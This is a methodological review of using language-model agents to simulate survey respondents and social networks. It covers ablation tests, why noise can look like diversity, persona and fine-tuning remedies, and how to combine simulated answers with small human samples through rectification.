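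Resemblance to a known pattern is not much better evidence. Agents may form echo chambers because the model's training data describes them, just as the model may reproduce the results of a published experiment. A pattern can also have many causes. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's example of multiplying with two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which gives the right answers even though most people don't multiply that way. Polarisation in a simulated network could likewise come from the prompts, the feed or the initial ties, and showing that it occurs doesn't identify the cause.

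The best defence of these simulations is that they can explore how something might happen without forecasting what will. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* cites the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which uses the house-moving rule mentioned earlier. The model shows that neighbourhoods can separate even if nobody wants complete segregation, though it doesn't reproduce any particular city. By this standard, the agents only need to be realistic enough for the pattern under study, and the researcher should claim only that the pattern can arise.

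That defence works for Schelling's model because anyone can read its one rule and change it. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language-model agents may be too complex to explain anything and too poorly tested to count as data. They still think simulations are useful for trying out ideas early in a project. Zhao and colleagues agree that a simulation can be useful without explaining anything. But once researchers use it to predict the effect of a new policy, they are making a claim about causes. They then have to say which part of the simulation represents which real cause, and provide evidence for that link.

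By this reasoning, the simulated Twitter was a legitimate way to raise the idea that following and reposting alone could produce segregation. Applying this idea to real platforms required evidence that the agents' choices resembled people's, and the ablation suggests that they did not.

### Checks before trusting a simulated society

Suppose the city with the congestion charge lets its simulated residents argue about the charge online, and they split into hostile camps of drivers and cyclists. The city should first delete "You are a driver" and "You are a cyclist" from the personas, then any strong opinions about traffic, and rerun the simulation after each deletion. If deleting one sentence makes the camps disappear, that sentence probably produced them. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that such tests should be standard, because matching overall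 human figures is not enough.

The ablation should change the factor that the conclusion is about. To conclude that the feed caused the camps, the city has to change the feed while keeping the personas fixed. It also has to show that the conclusion holds when the personas change. Michailidis and colleagues recommend publishing the exact persona text and the rules that produced it, such as the rating at which "like" becomes "love", because repeating the ablation requires both.

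The table of deletions shows that one outcome measure isn't enough. The city could compare how often residents reply across camps, how strongly they dislike each other and how many change their minds. It should choose these measures before seeing the results, and at least one should measure how much the residents differ. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* reviewed 21 influential studies and found that 14 compared their agents with human data. All 14 checked the average, but only nine also checked the spread.

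Rerunning the simulation with another model is useful but can miss the problem. Larooij and Törnberg repeated their basic simulation with two other models and got the same patterns, presumably because all three models were given the same kind of personas. Testers also need to vary the personas' wording. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Every persona described a strategic player who wanted the highest payoff, either in a paragraph or in bullet points. With GPT-5.2, cooperation was 76 percentage points lower with the bullet points. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2, so a builder who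 tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format didn't matter.

Changing how the agents' memory presented earlier rounds, by contrast, had only small effects. Ye and colleagues also separate changes in wording from changes in the social situation. In their echo chamber simulation, starting with slightly more ties between like-minded agents raised the share of interactions within the same camp from 46% to 54%. Networks could plausibly behave this way, so the effect limits where the conclusion applies. A result that depends on bullet points, however, is not evidence about society. Ye and colleagues recommend more checks for a causal claim than for an exploratory idea, and the most for policy advice.

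Researchers skip reruns partly because of cost. Larooij and Törnberg estimated that a simulation with 100 agents and 100,000 calls to the cheapest OpenAI model cost $5 in June 2025. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats, takes 1,000 runs and would have cost $5,000, or $100,000 with the larger GPT-4.1 (the review gives half a million, but the prices it lists work out to the lower figure). Testing a handful of persona deletions with ten runs each costs far less and would have revealed the problem with the simulated Twitter.

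A simple rule-based model shows whether the language model adds anything. For the network, the city could ask each agent beforehand how likely it is to follow a driver or a cyclist, then let a short program form ties at random with those probabilities. If the program produces the same camps, they were already present in the personas and the conversation contributed nothing. For opinions, a common choice is the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each person partly follows their neighbours and partly sticks to their initial view:

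new opinion = s × (average of neighbours' current opinions) + (1 − s) × own initial opinion,

where s, between 0 and 1, is how easily the person is influenced. Because the model only averages, no opinion can leave the range in which the group began. If the simulated residents all start between 40 and 60 out of 100 in their support for the charge and finish at 80, something other than averaging has moved them. They may have met a persuasive argument, or the language model may be pulling everyone towards its own view. The city can distinguish these by asking the same agents repeatedly without letting them read one another's posts. If support still rises, the debate didn't cause it.

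Comparisons with the Friedkin–Johnsen model have given mixed results. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), two political coalitions moved towards neutrality on nuclear energy gradually under the Friedkin–Johnsen model but abruptly in the language-model simulation. This difference doesn't show which is right, because the rule-based model is not human data either. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) cites a language-model system that followed real opinions on social media better than three classical models, including Friedkin–Johnsen. In its own experiments, however, opinions in some families of language models moved outside the group's initial range.

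An experiment on real people is a stronger check. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) simulated 13,835 users whose personas gave their age, gender and education but not their party. Adding two news posts to a feed of 40 raised the share of agents' actions that involved news from 1.1% to 7.6%, and adding four raised it to 12.0%. An earlier study with human participants found an effect in the same direction and of similar size per added percentage point of news, but it measured how much news people watched rather than what they liked or shared.

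This is encouraging for predicting how individuals react to a change in their feed, but it hardly tests interaction. The agents read real posts from a fixed collection instead of one another's, so errors had little chance to build up. The largest simulated effect also has no human comparison. Moving the two news posts to first and third place in the feed raised the share to 40.8%, which might reflect how people read a feed or just the weight the language model gives to the start of its prompt.

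## Correcting a stereotyped population without merely raising its score

If simulated residents are too predictable, their builder can tell the model to be diverse, raise its temperature, write longer backstories, adjust the answers to match human figures, or train the model on surveys. Most of these remedies improve some score, but a better score doesn't mean the residents have become more like people, because random answers can look very much like differences of opinion.

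### How noise passes for diversity

Randomness between model calls spreads answers out without giving any simulated respondent lasting opinions, but if you ask each question only once, the resulting spread looks the same as real disagreement.

Randomness also weakens correlations, by a known amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first answer × reliability of second answer),

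where the true correlation is what you would see if everyone answered with perfect consistency. Suppose attitudes to the congestion charge and to immigration correlate at 0.6 among simulated residents, who always repeat their answers, and at 0.3 among real ones. Adding enough randomness to cut both reliabilities to 0.5 gives 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3. The simulation now matches the human correlation, but it has no new differences between people.

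The stereotypes return when the noise averages out. If the city measures each attitude with ten equally noisy questions instead of one, the reliability of each average rises to 0.91 and the simulated correlation rises to 0.55. Among real residents whose answers have a reliability of 0.7, the same change would raise the correlation only from 0.3 to 0.41.

To catch this, you have to ask the simulated respondents twice, or work out from the model's probabilities what would happen if you did. Bang and colleagues calculate

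reliability = variance between respondents / (variance between respondents + variance within respondents),

where the variance between respondents is how much their average answers differ, and the variance within respondents is how much one respondent's answers change from call to call. They then divide the result by the reliability of real people's answers. A figure well below 1 means that much of the apparent variety is noise.

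### Instructions, temperature and backstories

Bang and colleagues tested the common remedies on three American political surveys. In the main survey, 622 people recruited online answered 14 questions on five largely unrelated issues, from climate policy to veterans' health care, and most answered again ten days later. Each persona listed a person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology.

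Before any correction, the personas' opinions on unrelated issues were far too closely correlated, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance as it does in people. The newest closed model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, gave the most extreme results, so using a better model doesn't by itself fix the problem. The comparison isn't quite even, because GPT-6.1-Sol answered the whole questionnaire in one call, while the two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 26B, answered each question separately.

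An instruction reminding the models that real people often hold mixed views lowered the correlations between unrelated issues by at most about 15%, and it made members of the same party even more alike in all seven combinations of model and survey. The gap between the parties also narrowed, which suggests that the models moved all the personas towards the same moderate answers. When asked whether an atheist should be allowed to teach, all of Gemma's personas gave the same answer.

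On the main survey, raising the temperature brought Qwen's correlations closer to the human ones but cut its reliability to about a third of the human level. It made little difference for Gemma, which already gave one answer a very high probability on most questions.

The team tried three kinds of backstory. They restated the profile in the first person, had the model write a short life story for each profile, and matched people to life stories the model had invented beforehand. With all three, Qwen's reliability on the main survey stayed between 33% and 59% of the human level.

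This unreliability looks like people changing their minds. Over the ten days, 8.1% of people's answers moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint. With these remedies, 14.9% to 18.1% of the answers from Qwen's personas did. If the city polled such residents before and after a public debate, it would see about twice the normal amount of opinion change even if the debate had no effect.

Real records don't necessarily make better personas. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, had a model write personas from people's film reviews, shopping histories and answers to other surveys. These rarely beat a persona containing a single demographic fact. On the General Social Survey, the total variation error was 0.169 with film reviews and 0.163 with shopping histories, against 0.151 with the single fact. One reason was that the model often guessed the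 person's demographics wrongly, which put the persona in the wrong group. Assigning personas by recorded demographics instead helped substantially. Personas built from answers to other questions in the same survey gave the most stable results, and they improved with more answers.

### What calibration cannot supply

In the earlier example of a hundred people, calibrating to toplines changes nothing because the stereotyped population's toplines are already correct. The correlation stays at 1, compared with 0.2 among humans.

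Calibrating by party changes the correlation between answers to different questions. In the first party, 60% of real people say yes, but all 50 simulated members do, so the software changes 20 of them to no on each question. Nothing in the personas indicates which 20, so it chooses them at random, separately for each question. It makes the opposite correction in the second party. The party figures now match the real ones exactly, but the correlation has gone from far too strong to about 0.04, which is far too weak.

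Real models' personas are slightly less uniform than this, so the change is less drastic. On the main survey, calibrating to toplines left the correlations between unrelated issues at 1.54 times the human level for Qwen and 2.43 times for Gemma. Calibrating by party lowered these ratios to 1.21 and 2.03. But the random changes also limited how consistent the personas could be. In 16 of the 36 combinations of remedy, model and survey, Bang and colleagues could not raise reliability to 90% of the human level, however decisive they made the model's answers. Kumagae and Kaneko likewise found that correcting the toplines removed only part of the coverage gap.

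Reweighting leaves every answer unchanged but counts some respondents more than others. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2026), in *Prompts to Proxies*, generate a varied pool of agents, then use a regression that sets most weights to zero to find a small group whose weighted answers match the human toplines. On 14 Pew surveys, this improved on ordinary prompting by 43% and cost about 80 cents per survey. They also tested on questions left out of the fitting, which guards against overfitting to the toplines.

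Wang, Khoo and Wang show that if one group of simulated people reproduces a survey's overall results, other groups can too, so a good fit doesn't show that the group contains the right people. Reweighting also can't add a kind of person who is missing from the pool. When Bang and colleagues reweighted their demographic personas, the error in the correlations hardly changed.

### Giving each respondent lasting differences

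Bang and colleagues' own remedy, latent-predisposition personas, gives simulated people individual differences that stay the same from one question to the next. It has four steps:

1. **Latent traits.** The software randomly gives each persona a level of political engagement (25% high, 35% medium, 40% low) and rates six values, such as tradition and security, as not very, somewhat or very important to them. It also draws deviations from the views of people with similar politics, such as being "somewhat more conservative" on taxes. Highly engaged personas have no deviations, moderately engaged ones deviate on about half of the issues, and the least engaged on about four fifths. This follows Converse's argument about political engagement.
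2. **Readout.** Instead of recording one answer, the software reads the probability that the model gives to each option.
3. **Sharpening.** It raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The team chose τ = 0.15, which turns a 60/40 split into 94/6. Two answers from the same persona would then agree 88% of the time instead of 52%.
4. **Calibration.** It adjusts the answers to human toplines, overall or by party, while keeping the personas in roughly the same order on each question.

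The method's personas include no individual's survey answers. Sharpening alone would be harmful because it would make every member of a party give that party's most likely answer. It works here because the first step has already given people with the same profile different most likely answers.

To keep noise from giving some methods an unfair advantage, the team also sharpened the other personas to about the human level of reliability. The table shows results for Qwen on the main survey, after calibration by party. The correlation error is the square root of the summed squared differences between simulated and human correlations over all 91 pairs of questions.

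| Personas | Correlation error | Reliability (humans = 1) | Correlation between unrelated issues (humans = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 1.65 | 0.52 | 1.21 |
| Demographic, higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Best of five diversity instructions | 1.49 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Life-story backstory | 1.46 | 0.43 | 1.02 |
| Demographic, sharpened | 2.54 | 0.94 | 1.66 |
| First diversity instruction, sharpened | 2.24 | 0.93 | 1.59 |
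| Life-story backstory, sharpened | 2.29 | 0.99 | 1.65 |
| Latent predispositions | 1.68 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| A second human sample | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.06 |

A builder who looked only at correlation error would choose the life-story backstory, which has a slightly lower error than latent predispositions, but this advantage depended on noise. After sharpening made the life-story and other alternative personas answer about as consistently as people do, their errors rose to between 2.24 and 2.54, compared with 1.68 for latent predispositions. The typical error per pair of questions was about 0.18 for latent predispositions, 0.23 to 0.27 for the sharpened alternatives, and 0.12 between two human samples.

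At 90% of human reliability, latent predispositions had the lowest error in all six combinations of the two open models and three surveys, and the advantage was clear in four. It was smallest for Gemma on a survey about federal spending, where the errors were 0.54 and 0.60.

The deviations on particular issues contributed most. Removing them raised Qwen's error from 1.68 to 1.85 and Gemma's from 1.84 to 2.36. Replacing all the traits with hobbies and daily routines raised Qwen's error to 2.10, so the gain didn't come from a longer prompt. The team also tried adding the deviations to the demographic personas' probabilities without mentioning them in the prompt. With Qwen this worked nearly as well as the full method (1.74 against 1.65 at matched reliability), but with Gemma it barely helped.

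I think the result for Qwen arises because this method draws the deviations at random and independently for each issue, which is bound to loosen the links between issues. The builder has in effect set the looseness by hand. The best evidence that this isn't just tuning to the test is that settings taken from half of the main survey also worked on the other two surveys, where the team changed only the issue names. But the simulation doesn't identify which real Democrats depart from their party on taxes or explain why, so Bang and colleagues don't claim that it represents individuals.

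The method has other limits:

- The builder has to name every issue in advance. When the team named only three of the five, opinions on the other two remained as over-correlated as with demographic personas.
- It worked only partly with GPT-6.1-Sol, which doesn't reveal its probabilities and so can't be sharpened. After calibration by party, the error was 2.22, worse than the 1.91 from a simple diversity instruction, because the model applied each deviation to every question on that issue.
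- Gemma's personas became too consistent. Only 0.4% of their answers changed sides between the two waves.
- All three surveys were American, in English and about politics, where party matters a great deal. Nobody has tested the method on other kinds of attitude.

### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning changes the model instead of its instructions. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four open models on 3,229 Pew questions. For each question and each of 22 groups, such as Southerners or Democrats, they trained the model to match the whole spread of human answers. This reduced the distance from human answers by 32% to 42% compared with the best alternative, including on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The paper's summary gives a maximum of 46%, but its results work out to 42%. With the largest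 model, the distance on Pew questions it had not been trained on fell from 0.138 to 0.094. For comparison, the distance was 0.178 when every option was given the same probability and 0.031 for a second human sample.

The improvement also extended to age groups missing from the training data. But each group was defined by only one attribute, and Suh and colleagues leave open whether the model would be right about groups that combine several, such as young Southern Republicans.

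A model can improve in this way without learning much about groups. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven models on answers from the World Values Survey, then tested them with the wrong country in the prompt. For one version of Llama 3, training raised similarity to the human answers from 0.613 to 0.823, where 1 is a perfect match. With a randomly chosen country in the prompt, similarity was still 0.786. Across the seven models, between 47% and 90% of the improvement remained when the country was wrong, so much of what they had learned was how people in general answer surveys. Even after training, the models' predictions varied less between countries than people's answers did.

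Suh and colleagues found better evidence that their model used the group in the prompt. After training, its predictions for people with one level of education were usually further from the answers of people with very different levels than from those of people with similar levels. Real groups' answers differ in the same way. The predictions did not show this pattern before training.

Both methods train on one question at a time, so they don't link a person's answers to each other. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) measures the consequences and proposes a remedy that uses two trained models. The first predicts how often people give each answer. The second is trained on complete questionnaires to predict each answer from the person's earlier ones, and it generates 16 complete candidate questionnaires for each respondent. The software then weights the candidates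 until the overall share giving each answer matches the first model's predictions, and draws the final population from them.

Because the software keeps or drops whole questionnaires, it doesn't break up the combinations of answers. Suppose the candidates for two yes/no questions split 30/20/20/30, as the hundred humans did in the example, but 60% should say yes to each. Weighting gives about 41/19/19/21. The odds of a yes to the second question are still 2.25 times as high for people who said yes to the first as for those who said no.

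The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on unfamiliar questions about personal values from the European Social Survey. The first two columns measure divergence from the human answers, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Training | Single answers | Combinations of answers | Error in Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 0.124 | 0.507 |
| One question at a time | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.363 |
| In sequence, with earlier answers shown | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.084 |
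| Two models combined | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.078 |
| A second human sample | 0.007 | below 0.001 | 0.007 |

Training on single questions gave good toplines but got the questionnaire's internal consistency badly wrong. Williams and colleagues similarly found that the better method for toplines was worse for correlations. Huang and colleagues ran 12 tests, covering two models, two surveys and three kinds of unfamiliar material, and the combined method had the smallest errors on combinations and consistency in all of them. When trained on only 1,000 people's questionnaires, it had an alpha error of 0.066, compared with 0.406 for training on single questions, so the method could be practical for a city.

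These measures don't show whether a simulated respondent would give the same answers twice. In this method, two people with the same background differ mostly in the answers they have already given. A second wave would therefore need each respondent's first set of answers in the prompt, or the model could produce a different person.

### Training on a range of answers

Ordinary fine-tuning on individuals has a different problem. Most surveys record one answer per person, so training teaches the model to give that answer with certainty, even if the person might have said something else. Wang, Chen and Wen, whose test with probability balls measured this range directly, propose replacing the single answer with a soft label, which is a set of probabilities estimated from similar people. For each person and question:

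1. Collect the answers of everyone in the training data who answered the same question.
2. Convert each persona into a point in a space where similar personas lie close together.
3. Draw a circle around the person and find the neighbours inside it. The circle is larger when the model currently thinks several answers are plausible.
4. Use the neighbours' answers as the soft label. If five of ten support the charge, three oppose it and two don't know, the label is 50/30/20.
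5. Train the model to match the label, and recalculate the circles every 30 training steps as its predictions change.

The radius in the third step is

r = C × (K / n)^(1 / (d + 2)), with K = (Σ √pₖ)²,

where pₖ is the model's probability for answer k, n is the number of people who answered the question, d is the number of dimensions in which personas mainly vary (28 here) and C is a constant that the builder sets. K is the effective number of answers, which is 1 if the model is certain and 2.9 for a 50/30/20 split. That makes the radius only about 4% larger, but in 28 dimensions a circle of that size should contain about 2.7 times as many neighbours. When K is close to 1, the circle shrinks and training becomes much like ordinary fine-tuning.

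Wang, Chen and Wen trained Qwen3-8B on 165 people and tested it on 28 others. The average total variation error was 0.57 without training, 0.40 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.27 with soft labels. The gains were largest on questions where people could plausibly give several answers. On the most clear-cut questions, soft labels were worse than ordinary fine-tuning on two of the four measures.

Most of this gain didn't require finding similar people. Using everyone's answers to a question as the label reduced the error to 0.31, about 72% of the way from ordinary fine-tuning to the full method. This was possible because the test used the same 100 questions as the training, so the result is weak evidence about new questions. The participants were also mostly young and university-educated, and the team trained on each person's most likely answer, which is cleaner data than a real survey would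 provide.

Soft labels can also bring back the problem of noise. Suppose that six of ten similar residents would always support the charge and four would always oppose it. The soft label is 60/40, and a model that learns it will make all ten waver. The overall spread of answers is right, but two answers from the same simulated resident would agree only 52% of the time. Testing against each person's own probability balls offers some protection, because it penalises a model that makes a decided person waver, but a builder with ordinary survey data couldn't run that check.

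### Fixing the test before tuning

All these remedies have settings, and choosing the settings that score best inflates the score. If a builder tries 32 equally good versions on a small test, the highest-scoring one will look about two standard errors better than it is. In *Mind the Gaps*, for example, the simulation company Semilattice chose which version of each model to keep partly by the same accuracy measure that it reports, and discarded models that trained badly. The paper acknowledges that a simulation can score well on this measure while losing the variety of a real population.

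The main safeguard is to choose the test before tuning anything. For the city, that means writing down which measures it will use, what result would be good enough, and how closely two halves of its human sample agree on each measure. Reliability should be one of the measures, because otherwise noise can improve the scores on most of the others.

The city should then set aside some questions and some groups of residents until it has finished tuning. Both are necessary, since in Cao and colleagues' tests the trained Llama 3 scored 0.88 on familiar questions in new African countries but only 0.78 on new questions in familiar countries. Holding back whole topics is better than holding back random questions, because answers about bus fares help predict answers about bus routes. The city can also repeat the test with the wrong group in the prompt. If simulated cyclists match real drivers almost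 as well as simulated drivers do, the model has mostly learned how residents in general answer.

At least one check should cover something that nobody tried to improve. Bang and colleagues used an experiment in which people read news stories that framed a political issue in a particular way and then rated government spending. The stories moved people's ratings on the relevant topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. They moved the ratings of Qwen's demographic personas by 0.64 and those of its latent-predisposition personas by 0.39 to 0.48, depending on how the team processed the answers. The latent-predisposition method therefore improved a property it wasn't tuned for, but a builder who used it to predict a message's effect would still overestimate that effect about fourfold.

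If the simulation fails the final test, the city can change it, but the questions and residents used in that test have then become part of the tuning, so the next version needs to be tested on new ones.

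## Combining simulated and human data, and reporting the result

The human answers that a builder collects to test a simulation can also correct it. Suppose 10,000 simulated residents answer the city's question about the congestion charge, and 62% support it. The usual 95% interval is about one point either side. But it accounts only for random variation in which personas the city sampled, so it would be just as narrow if the model overstated support by 20 points.

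High accuracy doesn't remove this danger. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet a regression on its labels gave an estimate about 30% off. The 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Rectification addresses the problem by estimating the simulation's error from a small human sample and subtracting it. Statisticians call the general method prediction-powered inference. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) adapted it to simulated people, with human answers as the gold standard and simulated answers as extra observations that may or may not be informative.

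### Subtracting the measured error

The city would proceed like this:

1. Ask a random sample of 400 residents. Suppose 51% support the charge.
2. Write a persona for each of those 400 people and have the model answer for them, with the same prompt it used for the 10,000. Suppose 60% of these simulated answers support the charge.
3. Subtract the error. The model is 9 points too high for the people the city can check, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 9 = 53%.

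We can also start the same sum from the human figure, as 51 + (62 − 60). The model predicts that the 400 people are slightly less favourable than residents in general, so the human figure goes up by two points.

The general version gives the simulation a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

estimate = average real answer + λ × (average simulated answer in the large population − average simulated answer for the people asked).

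With λ = 1 this is the plain correction above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulation. If y is a person's real answer, ŷ is the simulated answer for the same person, n is the number of people asked and N is the size of the simulated population, then

variance of the estimate = λ² × Var(ŷ) / N + Var(y − λŷ) / n.

Simulated respondents are cheap, so N can be large and the first term is usually tiny. The second depends on how well the model predicts each person's answer. The weight that makes the variance smallest gives the n people the same precision as

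n / (1 − r² / (1 + n/N))

people without a simulation, where r is the correlation between real and simulated answers across individuals. On their own, the 400 residents give a standard error of 2.5 points. The table shows what the simulation adds.

| Correlation between real and simulated answers | Standard error with the plain correction | What the 400 people are worth, plain correction | What they are worth, best weight |
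|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 points | 200 people | 400 people |
| 0.2 | 3.2 points | 249 people | 416 people |
| 0.4 | 2.8 points | 329 people | 473 people |
| 0.6 | 2.3 points | 486 people | 612 people |
| 0.8 | 1.6 points | 928 people | 1,040 people |

The plain correction makes the estimate less precise unless the correlation is above about 0.5, because it adds the noise in the simulated answers to the noise in the real ones. The best weight avoids this because it is small when the simulation is poor. It is about 0.2 when the correlation is 0.2, which gives an estimate of 51.4%, and about 0.6 when the correlation is 0.6, which gives 52.2%. Adding more simulated respondents hardly helps. Even with an unlimited number, the estimate from the 400 people would be only as precise as one from 417 people when the correlation is 0.2, or 625 when it is 0.6.

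The method doesn't assume that the model is accurate, but it does need the following:

- **A comparable sample.** The people asked must be a random sample of the population that the personas describe, or the builder must know how to weight them. If only residents who enjoy surveys reply, the corrected estimate will carry the same bias.
- **One procedure.** The same model, prompt and settings must produce both sets of simulated answers.
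- **Untouched answers.** Nobody may train the model, or choose the prompt, on the answers that measure the error. It doesn't matter if the model has read old polls.
- **Enough people.** The intervals are valid only for reasonably large samples. The builder should also estimate the weight on different people from those used in the estimate. The software that van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, describe does this by splitting the sample in two and letting each half set the weight for the other.

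### Why individual accuracy decides the saving

Tuning a simulation until its toplines match does nothing for rectification, and even a simulation with a perfect topline may not improve on the human survey alone. If the model is 9 points too high for everyone, the subtraction already removes the whole error. If the model's answers don't distinguish residents who support the charge from those who don't, the subtraction can't add that information. In the extreme case where every simulated resident says yes, the averages for the 400 and the 10,000 are both 100%, so the correction is zero and the city is left with the 51% from its survey.

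Answers from Peng and colleagues' digital twins correlated with real people's at about 0.2. At that correlation, simulation would add the equivalent of 16 people to the 400. The city would spend $104 on simulation to save $80 of interviews, using the example prices in van Loon and Kanopka's guide of $5 for a human answer and one cent for a simulated one. With a correlation of 0.6, the same $104 would save about $1,060 of interviews.

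The guide's rule of thumb is that a correlation above 0.3 gives a modest gain, above 0.5 a substantial one and above 0.7 a large one. By the formula, with a very large simulated population, each person counts as 1.10 people at a correlation of 0.3, 1.33 at 0.5 and 1.96 at 0.7.

People's inconsistency also limits the gain. If the test-retest reliability of an answer is 0.7, even a model that perfectly predicted each person's usual view could reach a correlation of only about 0.84 (the square root of 0.7). Combined with 10,000 simulated residents, the 400 real residents would then be as informative as about 1,220, so the simulation could replace at most about 820 interviews on that question.

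Results so far are much lower than this. Hullman and colleagues report that when Broska's team added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, the estimates were at most as precise as those from 11,275 human decisions alone. If the formula for an average applies roughly to these estimates, this gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

Rectification also reverses the advice against giving everyone with the same profile the same answer. With rectification, the best simulated answer is the model's average prediction for each person, because a random draw only adds noise. The prediction doesn't have to come from a language model. In Suchecki and Florès's European data, using the regression fitted to human answers (a correlation of 0.44 with people's actual answers) would make a sample of 400 people as precise as one of about 490, compared with about 430 using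 Gemini (a correlation of 0.28).

Pollsters already weight their samples by age, education and similar attributes, which captures some of the same information. The fair comparison is therefore with a properly weighted human survey, where the gain is probably smaller than over a raw average.

The method also works for experiments. To estimate the effect of the air-quality leaflet, the city would show it to a random half of the 400 people and have the model predict every person's answer with and without it. To get the corrected effect, the city would subtract the simulated effect for the people in the experiment from the simulated effect for the large population, weight the difference, and add it to the human effect. Predicting both answers for the same persona helps because much of the error is the same in both and cancels out.

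In one example from van Loon and Kanopka's guide, $5,000 pays for either answers from 1,000 people or answers from 970 people plus predicted answers for 7,500 more. The second option reduces the standard error from 0.060 to 0.043, about the same reduction as nearly doubling the number of people who answer. But the guide uses invented data in which predictions correlate with real answers at about 0.64 to 0.77, far higher than the correlation for the digital twins.

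### Dividing scarce human answers

Researchers can use human answers to train the model or to measure its error, but they can't use the same answers for both. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compared these uses on three questions put to Americans: what they had eaten in the past day, whether they lived better than their parents had at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The study used four small models and 100 human answers to each question. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true value.

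| How the team simulated people | No correction | Plain correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 56% | 11% | 4% |
| Personas written from earlier answers | 51% | 9% | 5% |
| Fine-tuned on earlier rounds of the same survey | 35% | 7% | 3% |
| Fine-tuned on a large collection of Pew questions | 86% | 19% | 3% |

The fall from 86% to 3% is less impressive than it looks, because the corrected estimates were mostly the averages of the 100 people's answers. The best weights on the simulated data averaged only 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 on the three questions. Using them improved precision as much as adding 1% to 7% more people to the human sample on average, and 14% at best. The plain correction made the estimates less precise, equivalent to losing 32% to 43% of the sample.

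Krsteski and colleagues then divided 1,000 human answers about diet between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest when they used 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. Using 80% for fine-tuning gave the largest gain in precision over human answers alone, but with more error and a lot of uncertainty. They recommend keeping most of the answers for correction. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), which reuses their method, takes their results to show that prompting, fine-tuning and correction complement one another.

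If the city needs only one average and all 1,000 people answered that question, it could simply average their answers. Fine-tuning on 200 of the answers leaves 800 for the correction. To match the precision of the simple average, the simulation has to make those 800 as informative as 1,000, which takes a correlation of about 0.45. Fine-tuning on 800 and correcting with 200 would take about 0.89. Fine-tuning therefore makes more sense with answers from older surveys, or when the model will also answer many other questions. For follow-up questions, Krsteski and colleagues suggest training on every available answer, though that leaves none to measure the remaining error.

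Correcting the overall figure can also make a group's figure worse. When the team shifted all the simulated diets to match the corrected average, the error fell for six of the seven groups they report, but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. A builder who wants group figures has to correct each one with a human sample from that group. If 40 of the city's 400 people are cyclists, the standard error for cyclists is about 8 points without the simulated data.

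### Many defensible versions

A builder must choose a model, a temperature, the facts in each persona, the wording of the prompt and whether to ask questions together or separately. Researchers call this freedom analytic flexibility, and it makes metric gaming easy even for an honest builder.

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) measured how much these choices matter. He simulated 85 real people in 252 ways, combining nine models with different settings, amounts of demographic detail and ways of presenting the questions. These people had answered one questionnaire about whether the world is just and another about their gut feelings towards Black and White Americans. Their scores on the two correlated at 0.26, but across the simulations the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

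Small changes had large effects on the correlation. The closest version used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave a correlation of 0.24. The correlation was −0.18 at a temperature of 1.5 and 0 at a temperature of 0.5. Versions that were better at ranking people by their belief in a just world tended to be slightly worse at reproducing the correlation.

A sample of 85 people is a weak benchmark. Cummins found that the correlation differed between two random halves of the human sample nearly as much as it differed between the simulations and a half. The version that most often outperformed a human half contained no demographic information, so it is very unlikely to have succeeded by representing those particular people.

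His second study is harder to dismiss. He repeated a test by Argyle and colleagues, in which a model predicts a person's missing answer from their other answers, using 500 people and 66 versions of the test. In the original study, the correlation between GPT-3's pattern of associations and the human pattern was 0.72. Among the 53 versions that gave usable results, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58, and a team could honestly have published either extreme. The best version used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5, a combination that had done rather badly in the first study, so a setting that works well for one questionnaire may work poorly for another.

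Cummins recommends three safeguards:

- **Preregistration.** Record the simulation's purpose, human benchmark and main measure in advance.
- **Reporting every version.** Plot the result of each reasonable configuration in order (a specification curve), so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on one of them.
- **Separate human samples for choosing and confirming.** Choose the configuration on one half of the human data and test it on the other.

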